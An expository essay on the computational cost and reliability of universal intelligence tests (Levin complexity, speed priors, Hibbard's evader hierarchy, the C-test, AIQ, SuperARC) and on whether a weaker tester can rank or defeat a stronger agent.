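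Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once the tester has found a program whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 40, it knows that a better one must have fewer than 40 bits and that a 25-bit rival must finish within 2¹⁵ steps. It can run every rival up to its step limit and then stop. Levin search tries programs in the same order to solve problems. Computing Kt can still take a lot of computation, since the number of rivals roughly doubles with every bit.

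An environment has no total running time, because it can respond forever. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) therefore add the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond on any of the first n turns. They prefer this to an average, which may not converge. But unless the tester can work out the longest time from the program itself, finding it requires trying every possible sequence of actions. With two actions and 20 turns, there are about two million sequences to try.

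Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 turns the same idea into a set of probabilities. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) analysed it in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, along with their own variant. The variant divides each program's usual probability of 2⁻ⁿ by its running time. Schmidhuber's original penalises program length more heavily, because it in effect squares the 2⁻ⁿ before dividing.

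Filan and colleagues prove that under their variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, a bound that Solomonoff's weights lack. A tester who uses the variant and stops after a million steps therefore misses at most a millionth of the total probability.

A tester can also sample from the variant with little computation when the task is to predict a sequence. Before each run, it picks a random time limit that is at least t steps with probability 1/t, so a program that needs t steps finishes with probability 1/t. If the tester also caps the limit at a million steps, a run takes about 14 steps on average even if no program ever stops by itself, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 is about 14.4. But a sequence that takes a million steps to produce comes up a million times less often than it would under Solomonoff's weights, so the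 tester needs more draws to find slow sequences.

Calculating the probability of a particular string is far more expensive than drawing a string at random:

| Weights | Share of an n-bit program that runs for t steps | Time that suffices to approximate the probability of a string |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 2⁻ⁿ | No computable limit |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2⁻²ⁿ/t | Exponential in the string's length |
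| Filan and colleagues' variant | 2⁻ⁿ/t | Doubly exponential in the string's length |

For a string of L bits, doubly exponential means something like 2 to the power of 2ᴸ, which has 309 digits when L = 10. These are upper limits on computation time. Filan and colleagues leave open how far they can be lowered, but prove that polynomial time is never enough for either speed prior.

The proof adapts the argument that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable. It first shows that if a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, a predictor based on either speed prior makes a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. If a program could approximate the prior in polynomial time, it could also generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that contradicts every prediction. The predictor would then be wrong at every step of that sequence, which violates the bound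 on its mistakes, so the prior can't be approximated in polynomial time.

A tester who drew the program knows the next symbol, so it can mark a guess as right or wrong, but it doesn't know whether the symbols shown so far gave the agent any chance of guessing it. To judge how well the agent could have done, the tester would naturally compare its guesses with the prior's own predictions. However, the result of Filan and colleagues means that a predictor good enough for all polynomial-time sequences cannot itself run in polynomial time.

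### How many samples

Even if every program ran instantly, the tester would see only a finite sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size for averages of independent results between 0 and 1. The probability that the average of N results is off by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2Nε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this has to equal 0.05, which gives N = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. The number does not depend on how strong the agent is, how many environments there are, or how complex they are. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.8 million.

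Running 18,400 trials is feasible if the tester only needs to place an agent roughly on the scale. Separating two good agents is much harder. Suppose they do equally well everywhere except in one environment of weight 2⁻²⁰, where one gets full marks and the other gets nothing. Their scores differ by about one millionth. If the tester draws separate samples for the two agents and wants to estimate this difference with an error no larger than the difference itself, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 8 trillion samples for each agent. At one trial per second, that would take more than 250,000 years.

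Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible variation in the results. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, the usual large-sample approximation still gives about 84 billion samples.

The tester can do far better by running both agents in the same environments with the same random events. Legg and Veness use this technique, known as common random numbers, to keep one agent from winning because it drew an easier sample. In the example, the two agents get identical results until the tester draws the one environment that separates them. The probability of missing that environment in N draws is (1 − 2⁻²⁰)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent after about 3.1 million draws. At one draw per second, that takes about 36 days.

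This saving of a factor of more than two million depends on the agents being the same everywhere else. A developer who has made one change to a program and wants to know whether it helped is in roughly this situation. Two unrelated agents will each win in some environments and lose in others. If they have opposite results in one percent of the draws, and one of them is ahead by a net 2⁻²⁰, the tester again needs about 42 billion shared samples to be confident which agent is ahead.

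A tester could also run every program of up to 20 bits once, instead of choosing programs by coin flips. There are at most about a million of them, because no program may be the beginning of another. This takes a third as many trials as the shared random sample, and is certain to include any environment whose shortest program has 20 bits. But each additional bit doubles the maximum number of programs. Neither method is practical for an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits, since the tester would need around 10³⁰ trials to have a good chance of including it.

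Many of the trials would be wasted anyway. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that simple environments often give the same reward whatever the agent does, and so cannot distinguish between agents. They suggest using only environments in which, at every point, at least two action sequences within the next n turns lead to different total rewards. Each trial is then more informative, but checking this condition can again require the tester to try a very large number of action sequences.

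### Do simple environments decide the score?

If nearly all the weight were on a few very simple environments, the difficulty of reaching complex ones would hardly affect the score. But the score would then be a poor measure of intelligence, which is Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's objection to Υ. In their example, about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less have roughly 95 percent of the weight, and an infinite number of more interesting ones share the remaining 5 percent. A sampler would keep drawing the same trivial environments. They also doubt that an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. They note that a genius who is clumsy at simple things would get a bad score.

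Hibbard's version of the objection, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), is that for any positive number ε, however small, all the environments above some level of complexity have a combined weight of less than ε. This must be true because the weights have a finite sum. But this doesn't establish how high that level is, which requires counting the environments.

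The 95 percent figure corresponds to a machine on which complexity levels 1 to 4 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 94 percent. In general, the total weight of a level does not halve with each extra bit, because each environment at the next level has half the weight but there are nearly twice as many of them.

Strings are easier to count than environments, and each string gives an environment of about the same complexity, in which the agent has to predict that string. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Solovay Functions* (2009) states that most strings of n bits have a complexity close to n + K(n). K(n) is the number of bits needed to describe the length n, which a program must include to mark its own end. Most of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits therefore have a weight of about 2^(−n−K(n)), and together they weigh about 2^(−K(n)).

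A standard counting theorem for K gives the same result when one groups objects by complexity. About 2^(k−K(k)) objects have a complexity of roughly k bits, and their combined weight is about 2^(−K(k)). K(k), the complexity of the number k, grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of k. For k = 1,000, a program needs about 10 bits to give the number and a few more to mark where it ends. The combined weight therefore falls slightly faster than 1/k, whereas in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example it falls like 2⁻ᵏ.

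Suppose that each level k from 2 upwards has a weight proportional to 1/(k × (log₂k)²), which falls about as fast as the theorem allows. Levels 2 to 4 then have 69 percent of the total weight, levels above 100 have 10 percent, and levels above a million have 3 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, because the theorem leaves open a constant factor, which the choice of machine can make tiny. On Hibbard's rigged machine, one chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have a weight of less than a millionth. So the claim in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score is true of some reference machines but not all.

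Complex environments can thus have a substantial share of the weight, but they may not much affect which agent scores highest. Most 1,000-bit strings have no pattern, and every agent guesses exactly half the bits correctly when averaged over all 1,000-bit strings. Environments built from patternless strings therefore add nearly the same amount to every agent's score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give a related reason why a complex environment can be easy. They describe an environment with two possible actions that behaves simply except after one sequence of n actions. An agent that acts at random has one chance in 2ⁿ of finding the complex part, or about one in a million for n = 20. If it doesn't find that part, it experiences the environment as simple. On their account, an environment must have a high K to be hard, but most environments with a high K are not hard.

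The critics are therefore probably right that simple patterns decide most comparisons between agents, though not for the reason they give. Much of the weight is on environments without simple patterns, but a large part of that weight doesn't help distinguish one agent from another.

### Giving complex environments more weight

A tester can use other weights. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention several, including weights that fall very slowly and weights that stay constant up to some threshold. Hibbard had earlier suggested leaving out all environments below a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set the minimum, that an agent of low intelligence would have nothing left to succeed at, and that large environments usually take longer to give a reliable result.

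Flatter weights would still leave the tester with too many environments to cover. If the tester spread the weight evenly over all 40-bit programs, each program would have a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The sampled environments would be more complex, but the tester would have almost no chance of drawing any particular one.

Hibbard's 2011 proposal drops the weighted average. The agent (the predictor) plays a game against the environment (the evader) in which each produces one bit per round. The predictor wins the round if the bits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Each sees the other's past bits but not the current one. The agent passes if there is some round after which it never loses, so it can take as long as it needs to learn. Hibbard considers this an advantage over Υ, which counts rewards from the first turn.

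The evaders form a hierarchy. In the version for finite-state machines, which are computers with a fixed number of internal states, level m contains every evader with at most m states. The agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds ranks higher. In another version, for Turing machines, each level limits how fast the evader's computing time may grow.

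Success against harder opponents now always counts for more, and the scale has no highest level. Hibbard proves that for every m some agent passes level m. That agent lists all the evaders with up to m states, simulates each one, and crosses off any that has produced a different bit from its opponent. It always predicts the next bit of the first evader left on the list. Eventually, every wrong candidate ahead of the true one has either been crossed off or started to behave identically to it.

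In exchange, the measure is more limited. An agent must beat every evader at a level to get any credit for it, although Hibbard suggests the rule could be relaxed to accept a fixed share of correct predictions. Agents and evaders are deterministic, so the measure excludes games of chance like the coin game, and it tests only prediction.

It also rules out sampling. Under Υ, 18,400 random environments give an estimate with a known error, but a claim about every evader at a level requires checking all of them. Even the evaders with exactly five states number about 50 billion, including copies that differ only in their state labels. For ten states, the number is about 10²⁷.

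A trial of ordinary length can't settle the result against even a single evader. The agent may still learn after a wrong guess in round one million, and it may lose again after a million correct guesses. If both players are finite-state machines, their combined state must eventually repeat, after which the game loops. But an agent with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so the tester might have to wait 2¹⁰⁰ rounds for the repetition.

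Hibbard accepts that the measure partly reflects computing power, because an environment with enough computing resources can defeat any agent. If a weaker tester can run only evaders with up to m states, all agents that beat them get the same result, "at least m". To find a stronger agent's limit, the tester needs an evader that the agent cannot learn to predict. Hibbard's general construction produces an evader that beats every predictor of a given size by simulating all of them. A copy of the agent with its output reversed would be enough to beat that one agent, but the tester would need as much computing power as the agent to run it.

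## What did the tests built on this theory cost, and what did they measure?

Since 1998, researchers have built several working tests on this theory. None of them computes Υ itself; the designers replaced its uncomputable parts with things an ordinary computer can handle. Some tests used most of their computing power before the exam, to grade questions or prepare an answer key, while others used it during the exam, to run environments.

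### Letter series graded by Levin complexity

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test (C for "comprehension") in 1998. As in part of an ordinary IQ test, the agent sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to give the next one. The alphabet wraps round, so a follows z. Psychologists usually measure a question's difficulty by trying it on people, but Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado calculated the difficulty from the series itself, using its Levin complexity, Kt.

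Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, reprints three of the questions:

| Difficulty | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

In the easiest question, each letter is three places after the one before. The question of difficulty 12 interleaves two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one moving forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g). One rule for the hardest question divides the letters into the groups cab, dbcc and ecddd. From one group to the next, each letter moves forward by one, and the last letter appears one additional time. A clumsier rule treats the first two letters as an exception and then repeats the group b, d, b, c, one letter further along each time. Both rules give d as the next letter, but after that the first gives d and the second gives f. If the question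 had shown one more letter, the tester would have had to decide which rule was simpler.

The tester sets the same number of series at each level of difficulty and adds up the fractions that the agent gets right at each level. Before adding them, the tester can also multiply the fractions by a factor that grows with difficulty. Hard questions therefore count at least as much as easy ones, whereas under Υ an environment's weight halves with every extra bit.

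In preliminary trials, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated with their scores on IQ tests. This is good evidence that Levin complexity measures something that people find hard. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a program can be good at letter series and nothing else, whereas people who are good at one kind of puzzle tend to be good at others.

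Grading the questions took a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that computing the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than 2 trillion program runs, or about 23 days at a million runs per second. If the number of programs grows by the same factor with each added symbol, that factor is between six and seven, and a 20-symbol program would take about 800 years at the same speed.

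The tester runs this search only once, and during the exam it only compares a letter with a stored answer. The agent doesn't have to repeat the search, because it needs to find the right rule but not to show that no simpler one exists. So an agent with very little computing power can take a C-test that took a great deal of computing power to prepare.

### A 960-line program that passed IQ tests

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a simple program of about 960 lines of Perl. The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question. For a number series, it checks a few standard patterns, including arithmetic and geometric progressions and the Fibonacci series. For some word puzzles, it tries every entry in a word list. It averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100.

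It is generous to say that the program passed. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before giving them to it. When the program couldn't accept a multiple-choice question as input, as with picture puzzles, they gave it the fraction of a point that guessing would earn on average. They had not yet written the parts of the program for number grids, directions or odd-one-out questions. Its scores also ranged from 59 to 112.5, and were highest on tests that relied on mathematics and patterns and lowest on tests of language and general knowledge.

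The program took human IQ tests, not the C-test. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues infer in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011) that simple programs could do well on C-tests too. That is likely for a series like a, d, g, j, but less certain for the question of difficulty 14, which follows none of the standard patterns.

Sanghi and Dowe attribute the program's success to the simplicity of the tester's job. Giving an IQ test requires little intelligence, because the tester needs little more than a list of questions with known answers. They argue that this makes the test easier to pass than a conversation with a judge who can follow up on earlier replies. Their argument applies to any test that is easy to give and has a fixed format, because the agent's designer can prepare for the format. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) returned to the subject in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, after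 a researcher named Detterman challenged AI developers to evaluate their systems with IQ tests.

### Grading a task by its simplest solution

Legg and Veness object that the C-test is not a complete test of intelligence because the agent can't explore by trying actions to see what happens. A tester could use interactive environments instead, but Hernández-Orallo points out that the C-test's way of grading wouldn't work for them. In a letter series, the shortest program that produces the series is both the task and the solution. In an interactive environment, the program that runs the environment is different from the program that does well in it, and a very complex environment may need only a very simple agent.

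*C-tests revisited* therefore measures an environment's difficulty by the length of the shortest agent program that does acceptably well there, for example by earning at least 90 percent of the maximum reward on average. Difficulty is lowest when every agent earns the maximum reward whatever it does, however complex the environment is, and infinite when no agent can do acceptably well.

On this scale, an agent whose program is 80 bits long can't succeed at any task of difficulty above 80. If it did, the agent itself would be an 80-bit solution, so the task's difficulty would be 80 or less. Every agent's results therefore fall to zero above some level of difficulty, and the tester can add them up over all levels without giving harder ones less weight.

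This guarantee depends on ignoring the agent's computing power. Hernández-Orallo also considers a version that adds the logarithm of the agent's running time to the length of its program, as in Levin complexity. Under that version, a very short program that runs for a very long time may succeed at tasks of any difficulty, unless the tester sets a time limit.

Grading would take even more computation than in the C-test. To establish that an environment has a difficulty of 40, the tester would have to rule out every agent program shorter than 40 bits. There can be about a trillion of these, and the tester would have to run each one long enough to estimate its average reward. If the tester skips some, it knows only that the difficulty is no higher than the length of the best solution it has found.

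### AIQ, a test without grading

Legg and Veness avoided grading altogether in their 2011 test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, by drawing BF programs at random.

On each turn, the tester writes the agent's latest actions on the program's input tape, runs the program for up to 1,000 steps, and reads a reward and an observation from the output tape. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments could include chance. They removed pointless code, such as a plus sign followed by a minus sign, and discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read or to write. The first bit of each program determines whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

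They tested six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq keeps the average reward of each action and ignores the observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ) is a version that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates the ideal agent AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures before each action.

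In trials of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in this order, as Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. The ranking was much the same when the tapes used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and when the reward and the observation swapped places on the output tape.

Raising the limit on computing steps had no measurable effect. This is encouraging for a weak tester, which has to use a low limit. But most of the agents were simple learners that probably could not have learned much about a slow, complicated environment, so the result may not hold for stronger agents.

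Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. They sorted the programs into groups by length and by the instructions they contained, then ran more trials in the groups where the results varied most. This made the test about four times as efficient. Running each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, usually improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. They also spread the work over several processor cores, which could make the test ten times faster but did not reduce the total computation.

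The sample was less trivial than critics of Υ might expect. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 acceptable programs and found that a significant share had 20 symbols (roughly 60 bits) or more. Almost 40 percent had 10 symbols or fewer, and the improved sampling method cut that share to 20 percent in a test of HLQ(λ). They found the individual environments with fewer than 5 symbols dull and many of those with 30 symbols incomprehensible. These lengths are only upper limits on the environments' complexity.

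The tester's 10,000 samples of 100,000 turns each come to a billion turns. At no more than 1,000 steps per turn, that is at most a trillion steps, not counting any repeats with reversed rewards. Freq needs only a few operations per turn, so the tester may well have used more computation than Freq did. MC-AIXI took far more computation to run, and the test still ranked it highest.

Legg and Veness also varied how many futures MC-AIXI simulated before each action, and it scored higher when it simulated more. Basing its predictions on more of the past seemed to stop helping at a depth of about eight, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. The tester's limit stayed at 1,000 steps throughout, so a tester with fixed resources could detect an increase in the agent's computing power. This is the best evidence from these tests that a weaker tester can measure a stronger agent.

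AIQ has two limitations. First, without an answer key, a tester can rank two agents but can't tell how far either is from the best possible score. Second, Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it ranked agents in the order they expected. They had tried only one reference machine, which they acknowledge is a single data point, and nobody can check an expected order for agents stronger than any known system.

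### An adaptive test and a trial with people

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to reduce the number of trials by choosing environments more carefully. They wanted their "anytime intelligence test" to measure any agent, fast or slow, and to give a score whenever the tester stopped it. The score would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

The test's environments must respond promptly, always let the agent's actions affect its rewards, and be balanced, meaning that random actions earn zero on average. Balance lets the tester sensibly combine scores from different environments. The tester then adjusts the difficulty to the agent's level, as some computerised exams do for people. This saves trials on environments that are far too easy or far too hard, but the tester still needs a supply of environments hard enough for the agent.

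In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version of the test on people. It was not adaptive and ignored speed. In each environment, the subject moves between cells in a small network. Two programmed characters, Good and Evil, also move between the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. Subjects can see all the cells and characters, but they have to find out which character is which. The researchers used neutral symbols because a skull and crossbones for Evil, for example, would have given people an advantage.

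The subjects were 20 researchers, teachers and PhD students from a university department. Each made 350 moves across seven environments of 3 to 9 cells, which takes about 20 minutes. On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259 on the same tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07, so people could have been slightly better, but a large human advantage is very unlikely.

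Q-learning had an advantage in the comparison because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned its two main settings for this kind of environment. They tried 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions with episodes of 10,000 steps. If each session had one episode, that comes to 4 billion moves before the test began. Q-learning started the test with the chosen settings but without what it had learned in those sessions. The tester needed very little computation, since it only moved two characters along fixed paths and handed out the rewards.

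Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They suspect that the problem was the choice of environments. Solomonoff's weights favour very simple patterns, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues argue that rich interaction is practically impossible even in the complex environments. They would give more weight to environments that require social skills or build on knowledge the agent has already acquired. Legg and Veness object that the environments didn't come from a universal machine. They suspect that the patterns were of a simple random kind that algorithms handle better than people do.

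The researchers found that scores were lower in more complex environments. They estimated complexity by running a file compressor on the sequences of moves that Good and Evil followed. The correlation between this estimate and the reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. So the test did measure some skill. Q-learning may really be as good as people at learning short repeating patterns from rewards, in which case the mistake would be to call that skill general intelligence.

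*Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, aimed to check whether the measured difference between people and Q-learning matched the real one. This check works only because we already have a firm opinion about which is more intelligent. If the subjects had been two unfamiliar machines, a tie would not have made anyone doubt the test.

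### How trillions of small machines became an answer key

The most recent of these tests returns to sequences but gives them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) gave these models short binary strings and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. The tester can easily check whether a formula works by running it and comparing the output with the string. To judge how good the formula is, the tester needs to know how far the string can be compressed, which requires an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity.

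The estimates come from a large table of small Turing machines. The procedure, known as the Coding Theorem Method, has three steps:

1. Run a very large number of small machines on a blank tape.
2. Count how often each string appears among the outputs of the machines that halt.
3. Convert the frequency into bits, so that a string that makes up one in 1,024 of the outputs gets a complexity of 10.

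The conversion relies on the coding theorem, so it is accurate only up to a constant.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2014) covered all the machines with five states and two symbols. Each machine has ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. An instruction can write either symbol, move left or right, and go to any of the five states, which gives 20 options, or it can write either symbol and halt, which gives two more. There are therefore 22¹⁰, or about 27 trillion, such machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues used reduction techniques to avoid simulating each one separately.

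Some of these machines never halt, so the tester again has to decide when to stop waiting. For the smallest machines, mathematicians know the longest time a halting machine can run, so the tester can wait that long. For others, the method relies on an educated guess, according to *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023).

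The table covers only short strings. For a longer one, the tester uses the Block Decomposition Method, which cuts the string into blocks, looks up the complexity of each different block, and adds the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. If a 12-bit block occurs eight times in a row, the estimate is the complexity of the block plus 3 bits. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss patterns that cross block boundaries, and that changing the block size can change how strings rank. Over long distances the method detects only statistical regularities, so it would have much the same trouble with a million digits of π as a file compressor would.

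Even for short strings, the table gives only a rough order. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* reports that the output frequencies sort strings mainly by length. Among strings of the same length, the simplest are clearly at the top, but it is hard to tell whether those at the bottom are more random than those in the middle.

The choice of reference machine also matters more for short strings than for long ones, because a difference of 20 bits is more than the whole length of a 12-bit string.

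### What the SuperARC scores mean

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues sort the correct answers into three types. A "print" answer just copies the string. An "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones. The remaining correct answers, which do neither, count as real formulas. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of the model's answers that are real formulas, lists of positions and copies. Wrong answers earn nothing. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures compression. To calculate it, the tester divides the estimated complexity of the string by that of the model's formula, after adjusting both for length, and applies a function (the hyperbolic tangent) that keeps the result below 1. If the two complexities are equal, δ is 0.76.

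These are some of the results for 100 binary strings:

| System | Its answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The method behind the answer key | All real formulas | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | All lists of positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% real formulas, 14% lists of positions, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | All copies | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | All wrong | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues did not measure the score of 1.000. They write that the method "would achieve" perfect scores by design, since the same method supplies the complexity estimates. They put AIXI in the same row, although no computer can run it.

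GPT-4.5 got the highest score of any language model, and all its answers were correct, but it scored only 0.042 because the rule divides the value of a list of positions by ten and its lists compressed the strings poorly. A model that copied every string correctly would score about 0.008. Penalizing lists and copies makes sense when a string has a pattern, but the shortest description of a patternless string is roughly a copy of it. For any such strings in the set, the rule gives what may be the best possible answer a hundredth of the credit.

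The scores of zero are harder to explain. Of the 28 language models in the results, 15 got every string wrong, including most of the newer ones. Several older models got every string right by copying it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around human abilities. But a model that can write working software can surely copy a short string of zeros and ones, so it is more likely that the newer models tried to find a formula and failed, or that something in the prompt or the marking lowered their scores. The researchers used the simplest prompt they could, to avoid giving hints, so the results probably don't show the best the models could do.

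The models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, because well-known number sequences and their formulas appear in the training data. They therefore based the main ranking on binary strings alone, which is a reasonable precaution but also removed the sequences on which the models did best. To check the ranking, they repeatedly drew samples from the same 100 strings and found that the scores were stable. This makes it less likely that a few unusual strings decided the result, but resampling can't reveal a fault in the answer key, the prompt or the scoring rule.

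In another of their experiments, three forecasting models had to predict the last digit of a binary string. The tester only had to hide a digit it already knew, so it could mark the answers without estimating complexity. On strings with a clear recursive structure, Lag-Llama was right about 70 percent of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

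The main ranking covers models from 2024 to the end of 2025, and there are plans to update it as new ones appear.

Researchers did most of the tester's computation years before the exam, when they ran the small machines. Looking up a string now takes very little computation. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast their method with the billions of dollars spent on training language models, so if we count training, the agents almost certainly used far more computation than the tester. A weaker tester thus marked stronger agents, but only on strings short enough for its table. Extending the table to six-state machines would mean covering 26¹² of them, about 3,600 times as many as with five states, and some would run far longer before halting.

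The scale also stops at 1, so the test could not show that an agent was better than the method that made the answer key, even if the agent found a shorter description of a string than the one behind the key.

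## Can a weaker tester set a task that is hard for a stronger agent?

The SuperARC tester could only use strings short enough for its table. A tester with a copy of the agent's program can work without a table by running the copy and writing a sequence that the agent gets wrong at every step. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that this works against every predictor, meaning any program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always produces a guess at the next one.

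### Running the agent and writing the opposite bit

The tester runs the predictor on the empty sequence and writes down the opposite of its guess. It then runs the predictor on that one bit, writes down the opposite again, and continues in the same way. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie:

| Step | Bits so far | Predictor's guess | Tester writes |
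|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong all six times and will always be wrong. The program that writes the sequence consists of the predictor and a short loop that runs it and flips each answer. If the predictor takes up 10,000 bits and the loop 100, the sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most 10,100 bits. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

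The tester can also defeat a predictor that makes some of its guesses at random. The tester runs the predictor many times to estimate which bit it is less likely to guess, then writes that bit. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

This method gives a weak tester no advantage, and neither does the reversed copy that beats an agent in Hibbard's game, because running a copy takes as much computation as the agent uses. Legg points out that the result also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, because flipping one bit takes almost no computation. An agent that spends a billion steps on each guess therefore fails on some sequence that takes little more than a billion steps per bit to write. A tester limited to a million steps per bit can't write that sequence by running the agent.

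A tester may be able to defeat the same agent with less computation than Legg's method uses. The sequence in the table alternates 1 and 0, so a tester can write it without running the predictor. A better predictor looks up the previous occurrence of the latest bit and guesses the bit that followed it, or 0 if there is none. It predicts the alternating sequence correctly from the fourth bit on. Against this predictor, Legg's method produces 110 followed by endless repetitions of 1100, which also takes almost no computation to write. The method is therefore sufficient to defeat an agent, but the computation it uses is only an upper limit on what the tester needs.

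A sequence designed to defeat one agent is also a poor way to rank several. A simple program that always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets nearly full marks on the alternating sequence. In a live exam, the tester could skip the simulation by waiting for the agent's guess and then announcing the opposite bit. This takes almost no computation, but every agent would score zero.

### Why a short program can't learn every simple sequence

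Legg, like Hibbard, lets a predictor take as long as it needs before it stops making mistakes. By this standard, a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a million coin flips and continues with zeros forever.

Legg proves that any predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. If the predictor were much simpler than that, the sequence that contradicts all its guesses would also have a complexity below n bits. The predictor would then have to learn that sequence, but it gets every bit of it wrong.

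A predictor only slightly more complex than n bits is enough. Among the programs of up to n bits, some number h produce bits forever, and Legg's predictor has h built in. To guess the next bit, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced enough bits. It then eliminates wrong candidates, as Hibbard's agent does with its list of evaders. No general procedure can compute h, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but not how to write it.

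One sequence can also defeat many predictors at once. For example, one predictor might always guess 0 and another always guess 1. At each step, the tester picks the predictor with fewer mistakes so far, or the first if they are tied, and writes the opposite of its guess. This again produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and each predictor is wrong half the time. Legg applies the same idea to all predictors shorter than n bits. His sequence has a complexity only slightly above n bits, yet each of those predictors makes infinitely many mistakes on it.

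Legg adds that these limits also apply to agents that act, because an agent has to predict the rewards of its actions to choose well. A program about as long as the agent's is therefore always enough to defeat that agent. Program length needn't stop a tester, then, but the time such a program takes to run is a harder problem.

### One short program learns every cheap sequence

Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and includes at least one more bit, then predicts the next bit from the first of these in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the programs it keeps always include one that writes the real sequence, and every wrong program earlier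 in the order eventually fails to match or runs out of time.

This is consistent with the theorem that a short predictor must fail on some simple sequence. The predictor fails on the sequence that contradicts each of its guesses, but a tester using Legg's method would have to run the predictor to write that sequence. After only 40 bits, a single guess can take 2⁴¹ programs × 2⁴¹ steps, or about 5 × 10²⁴ steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about 56 days for that guess, and four times as long for the next one.

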